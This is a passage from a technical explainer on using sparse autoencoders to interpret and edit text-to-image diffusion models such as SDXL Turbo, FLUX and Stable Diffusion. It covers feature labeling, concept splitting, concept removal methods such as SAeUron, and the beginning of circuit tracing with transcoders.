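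The researcher chooses $k$ and the size of the dictionary. Activations in these blocks of SDXL Turbo have 1,280 entries, and Surkov and colleagues mostly used 5,120 features, four times as many. With $k$ = 10, enlarging the dictionary from 640 to 5,120 features raised the share of variance explained in one block from 63% to 74%. Doubling $k$ to 20 then raised it to 79%.

### Testing the features of SDXL Turbo

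SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that read the prompt. Surkov and colleagues switched them off one at a time for a few prompts and chose four whose removal changed the pictures the most: down.2.1 in the shrinking half, mid.0 in the middle, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the enlarging half. They decomposed the combined output of each block's attention layers and ten MLP layers, which the block adds to the residual stream.

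The training data came from one-step pictures generated for 1.5 million captions. Each picture provides a 16 by 16 grid of activations per block, so each block's SAE had 384 million training examples. The four dictionaries contain 20,480 features in total, and readers can explore them in EPFL's online demo, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*.

To check whether a feature stands for one thing, Surkov and colleagues took ten pictures at random from the 5% that activated it most and measured how similar they were, using CLIP. They did the same for individual neurons:

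| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random pictures scored 0.57 and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89. SAE features are therefore more specific than neurons on average, but in mid.0 the difference is small compared with the standard deviation among features, which is about 0.1.

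The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a label for each feature in down.2.1, such as "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs". They gave it pictures unrelated to the feature, pictures with gradually rising activation, and the pictures with the strongest activation. They found its labels for the other blocks unsatisfactory because those features' effects were too subtle.

They then tested whether the features activate for the concepts in their labels. For each label, they generated pictures from the 100 captions closest to it in meaning. The feature was active in at least part of the image for 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% of random ones. So a feature that GPT-4o labeled as eyewear might well be inactive in many pictures of glasses, either because the label is imprecise or because the model represents some glasses in another way.

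Next they tested the features' causal effects by switching on one feature at a time, with an empty prompt and all the block's other features off. The resulting pictures had a CLIP score of 0.19 against the features' labels, compared with 0.21 for the pictures that activated a feature most, 0.25 for pictures generated from the label itself, and 0.12 for random pictures. GPT-4o never saw the empty-prompt pictures, so the match is good evidence that these features help produce what their labels describe.

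A larger test, RIEBench, uses 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. The program generates both pictures from the same noise, and a segmentation network outlines the two animals. Each feature then gets a score:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{s_i^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_i^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{bunny}}},$$

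where each $s_i$ is the feature's average strength inside the animal's outline. The program adds the features with the highest scores to the bunny's run and subtracts those with the lowest. A good edit brings the picture closer to the pig prompt while changing little else.

In eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features gave a better trade-off than neurons or than copying the whole activation. The exception was deleting objects, because the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. Copying the whole activation was also very effective, and moving more and more SAE features gives nearly the same result. The SAE's advantage is that a researcher can move only some of the features that represent an object, such as a pig.

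### One sloth in four blocks

Surkov and colleagues also examined a single picture of a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. They looked at the nine most active features in each block:

| Block | On the sloth and its clothes | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | "Professor sloth", suit, shirt | Party lights, tents, people |
| mid.0 | Parts of faces, chest, neck | People in the background |
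| up.0.0 | Lower jaw, suit buttons, collar | Party decorations, top of a tent |
| up.0.1 | Animal hair | Glowing lights, shadows |

The "professor sloth" feature is the most specific to the sloth. Turning it down removed the sloth's face, which had looked like a 3D animation. But the jaw has a feature in a later block, and the fur has one in a block after that. The fur feature changes the color and amount of hair without changing what the animal is. This list is also incomplete, since it covers only nine features per block and four of the 11 blocks.

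From such examples the researchers propose that down.2.1 decides the overall composition, up.0.0 adds local details, and up.0.1 fills in color, texture and style. They are unsure about mid.0, whose features look meaningful but have subtle effects. To measure how local the effects are, they turned features down strongly and compared pixels where the feature had been active with pixels where it had not:

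| Block | Change inside the active area | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148 | 116 |
| mid.0 | 69 | 32 |
| up.0.0 | 105 | 38 |
| up.0.1 | 125 | 27 |

The largest possible change is 765. (The paper's caption gives the two areas in the opposite order, but only this order agrees with its text.) Turning down a feature in down.2.1 changes the whole picture, which is consistent with a role in composition. Turning down a feature in up.0.1 mostly changes the area where the feature is active. The areas that activate up.0.1 features are also the most uniform in color.

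In RIEBench, up.0.1 supplied most of the chosen features for edits to color, material, background and style, and up.0.0 supplied most of those for other edits. Surprisingly, down.2.1 supplied few, perhaps partly because the two prompts in a pair usually call for much the same composition. The counts also reflect only where feature activity differs most between the two runs, not how much each block changes the picture.

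The LocoGen results for SDXL offer some independent support. If LocoGen numbers the layers in the order they run, the group that controls objects starts in down.2.1 and the group that controls style starts in up.0.1.

### From one step to many

The SAEs were trained only on one-step generations, but their features also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in ordinary SDXL with 25 steps. The share of variance they explained remained high throughout, and after the first few steps, mostly the same features stayed active from one step to the next. Because SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL, the transfer between them is less surprising than it would be between two models trained separately.

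However, a feature's effect can differ between steps. When Surkov and colleagues intervened during only part of the run, features in up.0.1 began to work later than those in down.2.1. Starting the intervention later also preserved more of the original picture.

In ordinary SDXL, adding a tiger-texture feature at first had no visible effect, even at twice the usual strength. The cause was classifier-free guidance, which computes the noise estimate as $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + w(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0)$, where $\epsilon_c$ is the estimate with the prompt and $\epsilon_0$ is the estimate without it.

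Suppose adding the feature changes an estimate by $\delta$. Adding it in both passes moves the result by only $\delta$, because the change cancels inside the brackets. Adding it only in the pass with the prompt moves the result by $w\delta$. Adding it in that pass and subtracting it in the other moves the result by $(2w-1)\delta$. With a common setting of $w = 7.5$, the three effects are $\delta$, $7.5\delta$ and $14\delta$. Surkov and colleagues found that the last method worked best.

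### Layout first, style later

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three points in the run, using pictures from 200,000 prompts. The dictionaries again had 5,120 features, with $k$ set to 10 or 20.

They labeled features with a set of vision networks instead of a language model. The networks named and outlined the objects in the finished pictures for 40,000 other prompts. A feature received the label "tree" if its active area overlapped an outlined tree with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. Many features had several labels, such as "field", "lawn" and "golf course".

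The researchers used these labels to predict a picture's layout from activations at the first step. Their program finds the most active features at each position, averages the word vectors of their labels, and marks the positions where the average is close to a noun in the prompt. For the middle block, the predicted areas had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. Two areas of equal size have that IoU when about 41% of each overlaps the other.

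At this point the generator hasn't finished its first pass, and even its first estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognizable. But the activations already contain a rough layout of where the men and the palm trees will go. Some of the score may come from typical positions, since always guessing the middle of the picture would also be right some of the time.

Accuracy rose by the middle of the run and then leveled off, while the features became more specific. In a picture of a church, the area predicted for "church" at the middle step included the doors and windows. By the last step it excluded them, apparently because doors and windows had their own features.

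To test whether the features control the layout, the researchers tried to force an object into one quarter of the picture. At position $(i, j)$, they changed the block's contribution $\Delta$ to

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases}\Delta_{ij} + \beta\sum_c f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter}\\ \Delta_{ij} - \sum_c f_c & \text{elsewhere,}\end{cases}$$

where the sum covers every feature with the object's label and $\beta$ sets the strength. For style, they added one feature's direction everywhere. They tried a cartoon feature, a painting feature, and one for sea and sand, on 1,000 prompts:

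| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style closer to the target | Visible change from the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Chance is 25% for the quarter. The paper's running text swaps the early and final style percentages, but the results for individual features confirm this order. Early style edits changed the composition drastically without producing the style. Middle edits produced the style and kept the objects in place. Final edits changed little beyond fine texture.

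The style percentages make the weaker results look better than they are, because any increase in CLIP similarity to the target, however small, counts as success. The average increase was 0.021 in the middle stage, compared with 0.007 in the early stage and 0.006 in the final stage. For layout, the stages differed in more than timing. The strength $\beta$ was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, and the final stage covers half as much of the run as the other two. The size of the drop from 80% to 35% therefore doesn't reflect timing alone, though the examples do suggest that the layout had settled by then.

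In one of these examples, the researchers added "book" features to the upper left of a picture during the middle stage. The large book stayed where it was, but a teacup in the upper left became a book. At this stage, the generator could still turn a smaller object into something else, even though it could no longer move the main one.

### Following one feature through the run

A separate SAE for each step can't show how a feature develops, because feature 300 in one dictionary has no particular connection with feature 300 in the next. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, instead use one dictionary for all steps and adjust each activation $x$ to the step $t$ before encoding it:

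$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t).$$

A small network computes the scale and the shift, so the dictionary doesn't need separate features just because activations are larger or have a different average at some steps. In PixArt-α, replacing real activations with TIDE's reconstructions raised the FID from 7.30 to 7.45, while an ordinary SAE raised it to 7.93. But at the second-to-last block, the ordinary SAE did better, with 7.34 against 7.64.

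TIDE's descriptions are also much less sparse. Its dictionary has 73,728 features and a sparsity setting of 5%, which presumably allows about 3,700 active features per position. Its features include "near", "far", "shadow", and both an eagle and its beak. Huang and colleagues say their analysis supports coarse-to-fine generation, but their examples mostly show what features respond to rather than when they respond during generation.

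Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, address timing directly. They join a position's activations from six steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 into one long list, so that each feature describes a course over time. Neighboring steps are very similar, so they first subtract what a linear formula can predict from the step before:

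$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Suppose one feature appears at the third step and stays, giving strengths (0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4), and another appears at the fourth, giving (0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4). These vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so an SAE could easily confuse them. If the formula predicts that each strength will stay the same from one step to the next, subtracting the prediction leaves (0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0), which are perpendicular and nonzero only at the step where each feature appears.

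In the resulting dictionary, 64% of features had at least three-fifths of their change at a single transition between steps, compared with 4% without the subtraction. This measure favors the new method because it counts change relative to the formula's predictions. When change was measured as the plain difference between steps, the figures were 59% with the subtraction and 37% without it.

Yeung and colleagues then switched prompts partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps. They looked at the five features that had changed most and read off when those features usually act. This identified the right step in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% for chance and for the version without subtraction. They also trained classifiers to find the switch from the SAE's output under several designs:

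| What the SAE learns from | Follows a feature across steps? | Switch found, all features | Switch found, five features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole runs, predictions subtracted | Yes | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Whole runs | Yes | 31% | 33% | 58% |
| All steps, one shared dictionary | Yes | 35% | 32% | 53% |
| Separate steps, predictions subtracted | No | 63% | 42% | 44% |

The design that explains the most variance is the worst at detecting the switch when all its features are used. Yeung and colleagues conclude that reconstruction alone is not enough to rank dictionaries, because a dictionary of what is present at each step and a dictionary of what changes are useful for different questions. The five features from their own dictionary indicated when an edit happened but not what kind, and the study doesn't establish what individual features mean or cause.

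### Dead features in FLUX

The standard recipe failed at first on FLUX.1 schnell. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 99% of features died, although the SAE still explained more than 60% of the variance. A few dozen directions contain most of the variance in FLUX's residual stream, so an SAE can reduce its error a lot by reconstructing only those.

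They fixed this by rescaling the activations so that every principal component had the same variance, which brought the share of dead features below 30%. As in the work on denoising steps, the features the SAE learned depended on how error was defined.

Google's Gemini then described each feature from its most activating pictures and scored how well the description fitted. SAE features scored better than MLP neurons from the same model, though a few neurons scored extremely well. On this evidence, Cammarata's claim that neurons are already clean doesn't easily apply to FLUX.

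Steering worked only when the prompt was already close to the feature. For example, an anime feature changed pictures for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that later layers can't make much use of a feature unrelated to the image the earlier layers have started.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained. With ten active features, the SAEs Surkov and colleagues trained did not explain 26% to 41% of the variance, depending on the block. The SAEs Tinaz and colleagues trained on activations from the pass with the prompt did not explain 35% to 63%. Replacing down.2.1's output with its SAE reconstruction changed the images by an LPIPS distance of 0.26, a change Surkov and colleagues consider minor.

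Both groups avoid this error when they edit pictures. They add a feature's direction to the original activation instead of rebuilding the activation from its features, so whatever the SAE missed stays in place. This works well for editing but not for explanation, because a list of the features active on the sloth could still omit something the generator needs to draw it.

The features can also depend on the training run. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) cites a paper from the same year titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. But Surkov and colleagues mention preliminary results from language models in which separate runs produced largely the same features.

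One SAE might describe a penguin on ice with the features "penguin" and "glacier", while another might use a single feature for the whole scene. The single feature takes up only one of the $k$ features allowed to be active, so the sparsity limit may favor it. Both dictionaries could support successful edits, so a successful edit doesn't show that the generator itself divides the scene the way the dictionary does. This matters more for counting the parts of a concept than for finding a useful control.

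Labels are another weak point, because a feature's strongest examples may not represent its usual behavior. Tinaz and colleagues criticize labels that a language model writes from a few dozen pictures. They instead used 40,000 prompts and a fixed overlap rule. Their method can only name objects that the vision networks outline, and they had to look through the top pictures themselves to find the cartoon and painting features. GPT-4o's labels for SDXL Turbo did at least reflect weaker activations too.

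Some features have no clear label. Tinaz and colleagues found features that activate only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture shows. They suspect that the SAE uses them to reduce its error when it can't find $k$ meaningful features. But these features may also reflect positional information in the model's activations. In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues could recover a position's coordinates from its activation with at least 95% accuracy, although the model receives no explicit information about position.

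High scores for labels may not mean much either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that such scores don't separate a trained network from one with random weights. Shabalin and colleagues warn that their own scores may reflect simple properties such as color. They also tried a dictionary made of activations from the training data, and it scored about as well as the SAE. But when they looked at the features, the SAE's more often represented objects such as hats and faces, while the other dictionary's mostly represented colors and textures.

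The best reply is to intervene on the features. A random network couldn't turn a bunny into a pig, so the edits in RIEBench depend on something the generator learned. But the researchers ran these tests on selected features or groups of features. Only the empty-prompt test covered a whole dictionary, and only for one block.

Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are worth using. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority, in an update that *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites. Some researchers prefer transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, as in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025). Others still build on SAEs, and *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses them to erase concepts from image generators.

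SAEs have had mixed practical results in image generators. Huang and colleagues compared ways of making Stable Diffusion 1.4 safer, using a benchmark of prompts that can produce inappropriate pictures. The prompts produced such pictures 17.8% of the time with the original model and 0.64% with TIDE, which uses an SAE. RECE, an earlier erasure method that doesn't use one, reached 0.80% and did less damage to ordinary pictures (an FID of 17.0, compared with 19.7 for TIDE).

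## How many learned features one concept needs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may split one concept across several features. Its dictionary may have no feature for "penguin", only separate features for beaks, black-and-white bodies, flocks and icy settings. Researchers call this feature splitting. When it happens, an engineer can't add or remove penguins by changing just one number.

### Why a dictionary splits "penguin"

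Splitting a concept into several features can lower an SAE's error. Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers, (4, 3) for a close-up of a penguin and (4, −3) for a distant colony. The two penguin pictures share the 4. Suppose also that the SAE may use only one feature per picture.

If the dictionary can hold only one direction, the best choice is (1, 0), which a person would label "penguin". It rebuilds both activations as (4, 0), with a squared error of 9 each. If the dictionary can hold two, the SAE does better with (0.8, 0.6) for close-ups and (0.8, −0.6) for colonies. Each direction rebuilds its activation exactly at strength 5, so the error falls to 0.

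A person who looked at the pictures that activate these two features would probably label them "beak" and "flock". Neither feature represents penguins in general, although the activations share the component (1, 0). Suppressing the "beak" feature would change the close-ups but not the colonies. The number of features per concept therefore depends partly on the dictionary size and sparsity limit that the researcher chooses.

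### One retrieved feature per edit

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single feature can change an image. They trained 150 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step. The SAEs cover five layers of each generator, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. Each SAE has 18,432 features, 16 times the number of entries in an activation.

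An edit starts from a text such as "red dress", and the program has to find a matching feature without any labels. It summarizes each feature by a visual centroid. From 10,000 generated pictures, it takes the 64 that activate the feature most strongly and cuts out the patch around the strongest position in each. SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, turns the patches into vectors. The centroid is their average, weighted by the feature's activation $a_{ij}$:

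$$v_i = \nu\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu\bigl(E(P_{ij})\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $P_{ij}$ is a patch, $E$ is SigLIP 2's image encoder, and $\nu$ scales a vector to length 1.

Direct retrieval picks the feature whose centroid is closest to the text vector for "red dress". This often finds a feature for dresses, which is no help in changing the color. Contrastive retrieval subtracts a reference text first:

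$$r = \nu\bigl(t(\text{"red dress"}) - t(\text{"dress"})\bigr).$$

Suppose the text vectors are (1, 0) for "dress" and (0.8, 0.6) for "red dress", and that a dress feature has the centroid (0.96, 0.28) and a redness feature (0.28, 0.96). Direct retrieval for "red dress" scores the dress feature at 0.94 and the redness feature at 0.80, so it selects the dress feature. Subtracting the "dress" vector from the "red dress" vector first changes the scores to −0.04 and 0.82, so retrieval selects the redness feature instead.

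A segmentation network then outlines the dress in the original picture. The program draws the picture again from the same prompt and noise, adding the feature's direction only inside the outline:

$$h'_p = h_p + M_p\,\rho\,R\,\hat u.$$

Here $\hat u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $M_p$ is 1 for positions inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, and $R$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and step. With $\rho = 0.3$, the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation.

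The benchmark has 100 target concepts, such as a striped shirt, curly hair and an open umbrella, each in ten contexts. Five contexts do not specify the attribute, and five contradict it, for instance by asking for a green dress. The score is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the target text. Xu and colleagues compared each single feature with a dense direction. They computed this direction by generating the target picture as well and taking the difference between the two pictures' average activations in the region. For both methods, they tried ten strengths in every case and kept the one with the highest score.

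This table shows the gain from a single feature as a share of the dense direction's gain, across 15 dictionaries from a middle layer. SANA is the slower model that SANA-Sprint learned from, and it reuses SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

| Generator | Direct: lowest, average, highest | Contrastive: lowest, average, highest |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 39%, 56%, 68% | 66%, 79%, 86% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 48%, 62%, 74% | 56%, 69%, 78% |
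| SANA | 42%, 57%, 66% | 72%, 82%, 86% |

One well-chosen feature can produce most of the effect of a dense direction, but a poor dictionary or a poorly chosen feature can halve the effect. Color and texture were easier to change than an object's state or shape.

The scores are probably somewhat too high because the benchmark uses SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, select the strength and grade the result. Keeping the best of ten strengths would also tend to give even a useless direction a positive score, and the benchmark has no randomly chosen feature for comparison. But contrastive retrieval had the same advantages as direct retrieval and scored higher in all 45 comparisons, so the choice of feature clearly matters.

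Making an edit with one feature does not show that one feature represents the whole concept. The same target can lead to different features because the reference text is "dress" in some contexts and "green dress" in others. The feature also only has to change a dress that is already in the image, within an outline that marks where the change goes. Nobody suppressed the redness feature to check whether the generator could still draw a red dress without it.

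### Accurate dictionaries with few working features

As in FLUX, many dictionaries had large numbers of unused features, even some that reconstructed activations almost perfectly. One TopK SAE on an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance using about 280 of its 18,432 features (1.5%).

Another SAE on the same layer explained 99.93% of the variance using 0.3% of its features, or about 55. It was a JumpReLU SAE, a type that learns an activation threshold for each feature. On average, 51 of those 55 features were active at each position, so the code was hardly sparse, and features like these are unlikely to correspond to separate concepts.

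Starting the SAE's bias at the average or median activation increased the share of features in use in every comparison. This matters for retrieval because the program considers only features that at least 64 different pictures activate. In the middle layer, the dictionaries had between 373 and 18,298 searchable features, and the three with the fewest were the worst at editing in every setting.

Above that level, more features didn't reliably help. Among the other 12 dictionaries for Nitro-1-PixArt, those with more searchable features tended to produce smaller gains (rank correlations of −0.48 to −0.76). Splitting could explain this, since a larger pool may contain narrower features. But the largest pools all belonged to TopK dictionaries, so the type of SAE could explain it instead.

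### Removing objects and styles with SAeUron

Removing a concept is a harder test than adding one, because an object stays in the picture if the generator has any other way to draw it. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used SAEs to remove objects and styles from a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 styles. They trained two SAEs with 20,480 features each, one on a block that strongly affects objects and the other on a block that strongly affects style.

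They score features much as RIEBench does, by taking a feature's share of the total activity in pictures with the concept and subtracting its share in pictures without it. They do this separately for each denoising step.

Suppose a beak feature makes up 20% of the activity in penguin pictures and 5% in other pictures, and a body-pattern feature makes up 15% and 0%. Subtracting the second share from the first gives both features a score of 0.15. An ice feature with 10% and 2% scores 0.08, and a flock feature with 5% in both scores 0. Suppressing the two highest-scoring features would target the beak and the body pattern, but the generator might also need the beak feature for parrots.

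Wherever a selected feature is stronger than its overall average, the program replaces its strength $f_i$ with $\gamma\,\mu_i\,f_i$, where $\gamma$ is negative and $\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength in pictures with the concept. For example, if $\gamma = -20$, $\mu_i = 0.5$ and $f_i = 2$, the new strength is −20. The negative strength pushes the activation in the opposite direction instead of only switching the feature off.

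For styles, one feature per step and $\gamma = -1$ were enough. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned both settings separately. A classifier judged the results:

| Removing | Target no longer recognized | Other concepts of the same kind still recognized | Concepts of the other kind still recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| A style | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| An object | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

They could even remove 49 of the 50 styles together and keep the last one largely intact.

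The number of features selected for an object ranged from 1 for cats and 2 for dogs to 30 for trees and waterfalls, with a median of 20. These numbers worked best on validation pictures, so they aren't minimum counts. Each number applies to a single denoising step, and the selected features can change from step to step, so the count of 1 for cats may mean several features over a whole run.

Cywiński and Deja also varied both settings for cats, dogs and towers. The figures are the share of pictures in which the classifier no longer recognized the target:

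| Features suppressed | Set to zero | $\gamma = -5$ | $\gamma = -20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 5.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 73.7% | 95.7% |
| 30 | 7.7% | 91.7% | 97.0% |

Setting even 30 features to zero almost never removed the object. The generator could still draw it from other features, from other blocks, or from the 18% of the variance that this SAE doesn't explain. A large negative strength works because it pushes the activation so far from the object that the rest of the network doesn't restore it. SAeUron's counts therefore measure how many features a researcher has to reverse to remove an object, which may be very different from the number that represent it.

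### When removing cats also removes dogs

The average for other objects hides severe damage to a few of them, because each object contributes only one-nineteenth of it. Cywiński and Deja report the results for every pair of objects, including these:

| Object removed | Features | Target still recognized | Other objects hit hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0.6% | Dogs 0.0%, rabbits 3.0% |
| Fishes | 2 | 2.6% | Rabbits 4.6%, frogs 10.6% |
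| Rabbits | 4 | 0.2% | Cats 0.0%, fishes 12.6% |
| Birds | 20 | 0.4% | None below 90% |
| Humans | 25 | 91.4% | Statues 88.6% |

Using fewer features didn't make removal more precise. Removing cats with a single feature also eliminated dogs completely, while removing birds with 20 features left the other objects mostly intact. Removing humans with 25 features failed.

In the first ten of 100 steps, the method selects the same feature for cats and dogs, which partly explains their result. This feature responds to the heads of both animals. Later steps have more specific features, including some for dogs' ears and paws. The dictionary thus has separate features for parts of a dog, and different animals share some of these features.

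The method works even less well on broad concepts. For prompts associated with violence, a detector flagged 46.9% of pictures made with SAeUron and 46.3% of those made without it. Cywiński and Deja think this is because their features represent visible things such as cat ears and whiskers, while violence has no fixed appearance.

Strong suppression can also spoil the picture. An SAE's feature strengths are never negative during training, so a large negative strength can produce activations unlike any that the generator normally has. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues measured this shift in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) and found severe visual artifacts. In their horse example, weaker suppression left the horses in place. The classifier's removal score doesn't reliably distinguish clean removal from a ruined picture, since both count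 as successes if the classifier no longer recognizes a horse.

Their alternative uses the features only to find the object. The program marks every position where at least one of the concept's features is above its average, then replaces the activation there with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same picture. This method reached an average score of up to 95.3% on UnlearnCanvas, a 3.8% improvement over the best previous SAE method for removing objects.

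Splitting does less harm here because the features don't all have to respond in the same place. A beak feature can mark a penguin's head while a body-pattern feature marks the rest. The program would miss only the parts of the penguin that none of the selected features cover.

### Using labels to gather a concept into one feature

Three of the same researchers had earlier tried to prevent splitting during training, in *SAEmnesia* (2025). Their SAE is trained on examples labeled with concepts, and an additional loss ties each concept to one feature, so nobody has to search for the right number of features. *SAEmnesia* reports trying one combination of settings instead of the 30 tried for the best earlier SAE-based method, a 96.67% reduction in tuning, and a 9.22% improvement in performance.

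Gathering a concept into one feature doesn't eliminate artifacts. In the later horse example from Cassano and colleagues, strong suppression produced artifacts with both SAEmnesia and SAeUron.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, go further and fix the dictionary's layout before training. They give every concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", its own block of ten numbers. In a prompt without the concept, its block is zero. In every prompt with the concept, the block contains the same ten numbers, which training adjusts along with a decoder matrix $W$ to minimize

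$$L = \lVert X - W\sigma(Y)\rVert.$$

$X$ contains the text encodings of about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, $Y$ contains the blocks, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The method needs no encoder or sparsity penalty because the labels already determine which numbers are zero.

To turn brown hair blond, the program sets the "brown hair" block to zero and fills in the "blond hair" block. The hair changed color in every one of the more than 50 pictures the researchers checked. Some showed characters with blond hair and blue eyes in settings where the training prompts had never combined the two. The researchers warn that hair color may be an easy case and that other details of the picture sometimes change. The method edits text encodings of prompts that name the hair color, so it reveals little about how the image generator draws hair.

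Labels don't fully determine what a block represents. If hats and horses always appeared together in the training prompts, the loss would depend only on the sum of their contributions. Training could then put part of the horse in the "hat" block without increasing the loss.

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also adds concept labels to the training signal but lets a concept keep several features. It trains the SAE so that the whole pattern of active features differs between concepts. For example, the SAE could represent a penguin with features for a beak and a black-and-white body, and a parrot with the same beak feature and one for bright feathers.

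### Discovered in the generator or imposed by training

SAEmnesia's training loss produces its single feature per concept, and El Harzli and colleagues chose to use ten numbers per concept in the supervised SAE. Successful edits with either method therefore don't show that the generator itself represents a concept as one unit.

An SAE trained without labels is a better test, but its training data can favor some concepts over others. Cywiński and Deja trained theirs on prompts that combined the same objects with each of the 50 styles, so style was one of the main things that varied. When they trained an SAE on only 25 of the styles, it removed those styles 99.8% of the time but the other 25 only 51% of the time. Removing an unfamiliar style also damaged the other styles, and the classifier then recognized only 67% of them.

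Xu and colleagues repeated the style test with their more general dictionaries, trained on activations from 475,000 ordinary captions. They used the same kind of score and suppressed one feature per style. Among dictionaries that kept at least 90% of other styles and objects recognizable, the best removed the target style in 53.8% of pictures for SANA-Sprint and 44.0% for Nitro-1-PixArt. Suppressing the feature for a different style removed the target style in only 3.5% and 1.2% of pictures, respectively.

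These rates are far below SAeUron's 95.8%. The generators and classifiers also differ, so the training data may not account for the whole gap. The averages conceal large differences between styles:

| Style | Removed, SANA-Sprint | Removed, Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 100% | 52.5% |
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Ukiyo-e | 75% | 2.5% |
| Pop art | 5% | 92.5% |
| Neon lines | 2.5% | 90% |
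| Red and blue ink | 5% | 0% |

The SAE found one highly effective feature for Van Gogh's style in SANA-Sprint, without labels or a training set built around styles. This is reasonable evidence that the generator already used a direction for his style. But neon lines had an effective feature only in Nitro-1-PixArt, and red and blue ink had one in neither generator. The comparison also used a different type of SAE for each generator, so the contrast could come from the SAEs as well as from the generators.

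Features are even harder to count when concepts are related. Xu and colleagues point to research on feature absorption, in which a specific feature represents some of what a general one otherwise would. A "bird" feature might stay inactive for penguins because the "penguin" feature already includes the traits they share with other birds. Suppressing "bird" would then leave the penguins in the picture. One proposed remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries to organize features from general to specific. It could contain "bird", "penguin" and "beak" features at once, and the number of features for a penguin would depend on which level one counted.

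## Bats, cats and stop signs in FLUX: a concept as a circuit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists the features that are active in one layer, but it doesn't show how they produce the features in the next. If FLUX has a "baseball bat" feature halfway through the network, something earlier must activate it, perhaps features for "batter" and "glove". Features connected in this way form a circuit. Mazur and colleagues traced circuits in FLUX.1 schnell, the four-step version of FLUX, with their method, DifFRACT. They then changed the features in those circuits to see how the pictures changed.

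### Getting past the MLP layer

The MLP layers are the main obstacle to connecting SAE features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. How much one feature affects another through these neurons depends on what else is in the input.

A single neuron illustrates the problem. Suppose its value is ReLU(bat + glove − 1), and the bat feature has strength 0.5. If the glove feature is at 0, the neuron's value is 0, and strengthening "bat" slightly doesn't change it. If the glove feature is at 1, the neuron's value is 0.5, and any increase in "bat" raises it by the same amount. The connection from "bat" to this neuron is therefore 0 for one prompt and 1 for another, and a real layer has thousands of neurons.

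A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP layer. It has the same form as a simple SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input, instead of rebuilding an activation from itself:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$L = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

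Each feature reads along one fixed direction $e$, its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and writes along another fixed direction $d$, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same position is then

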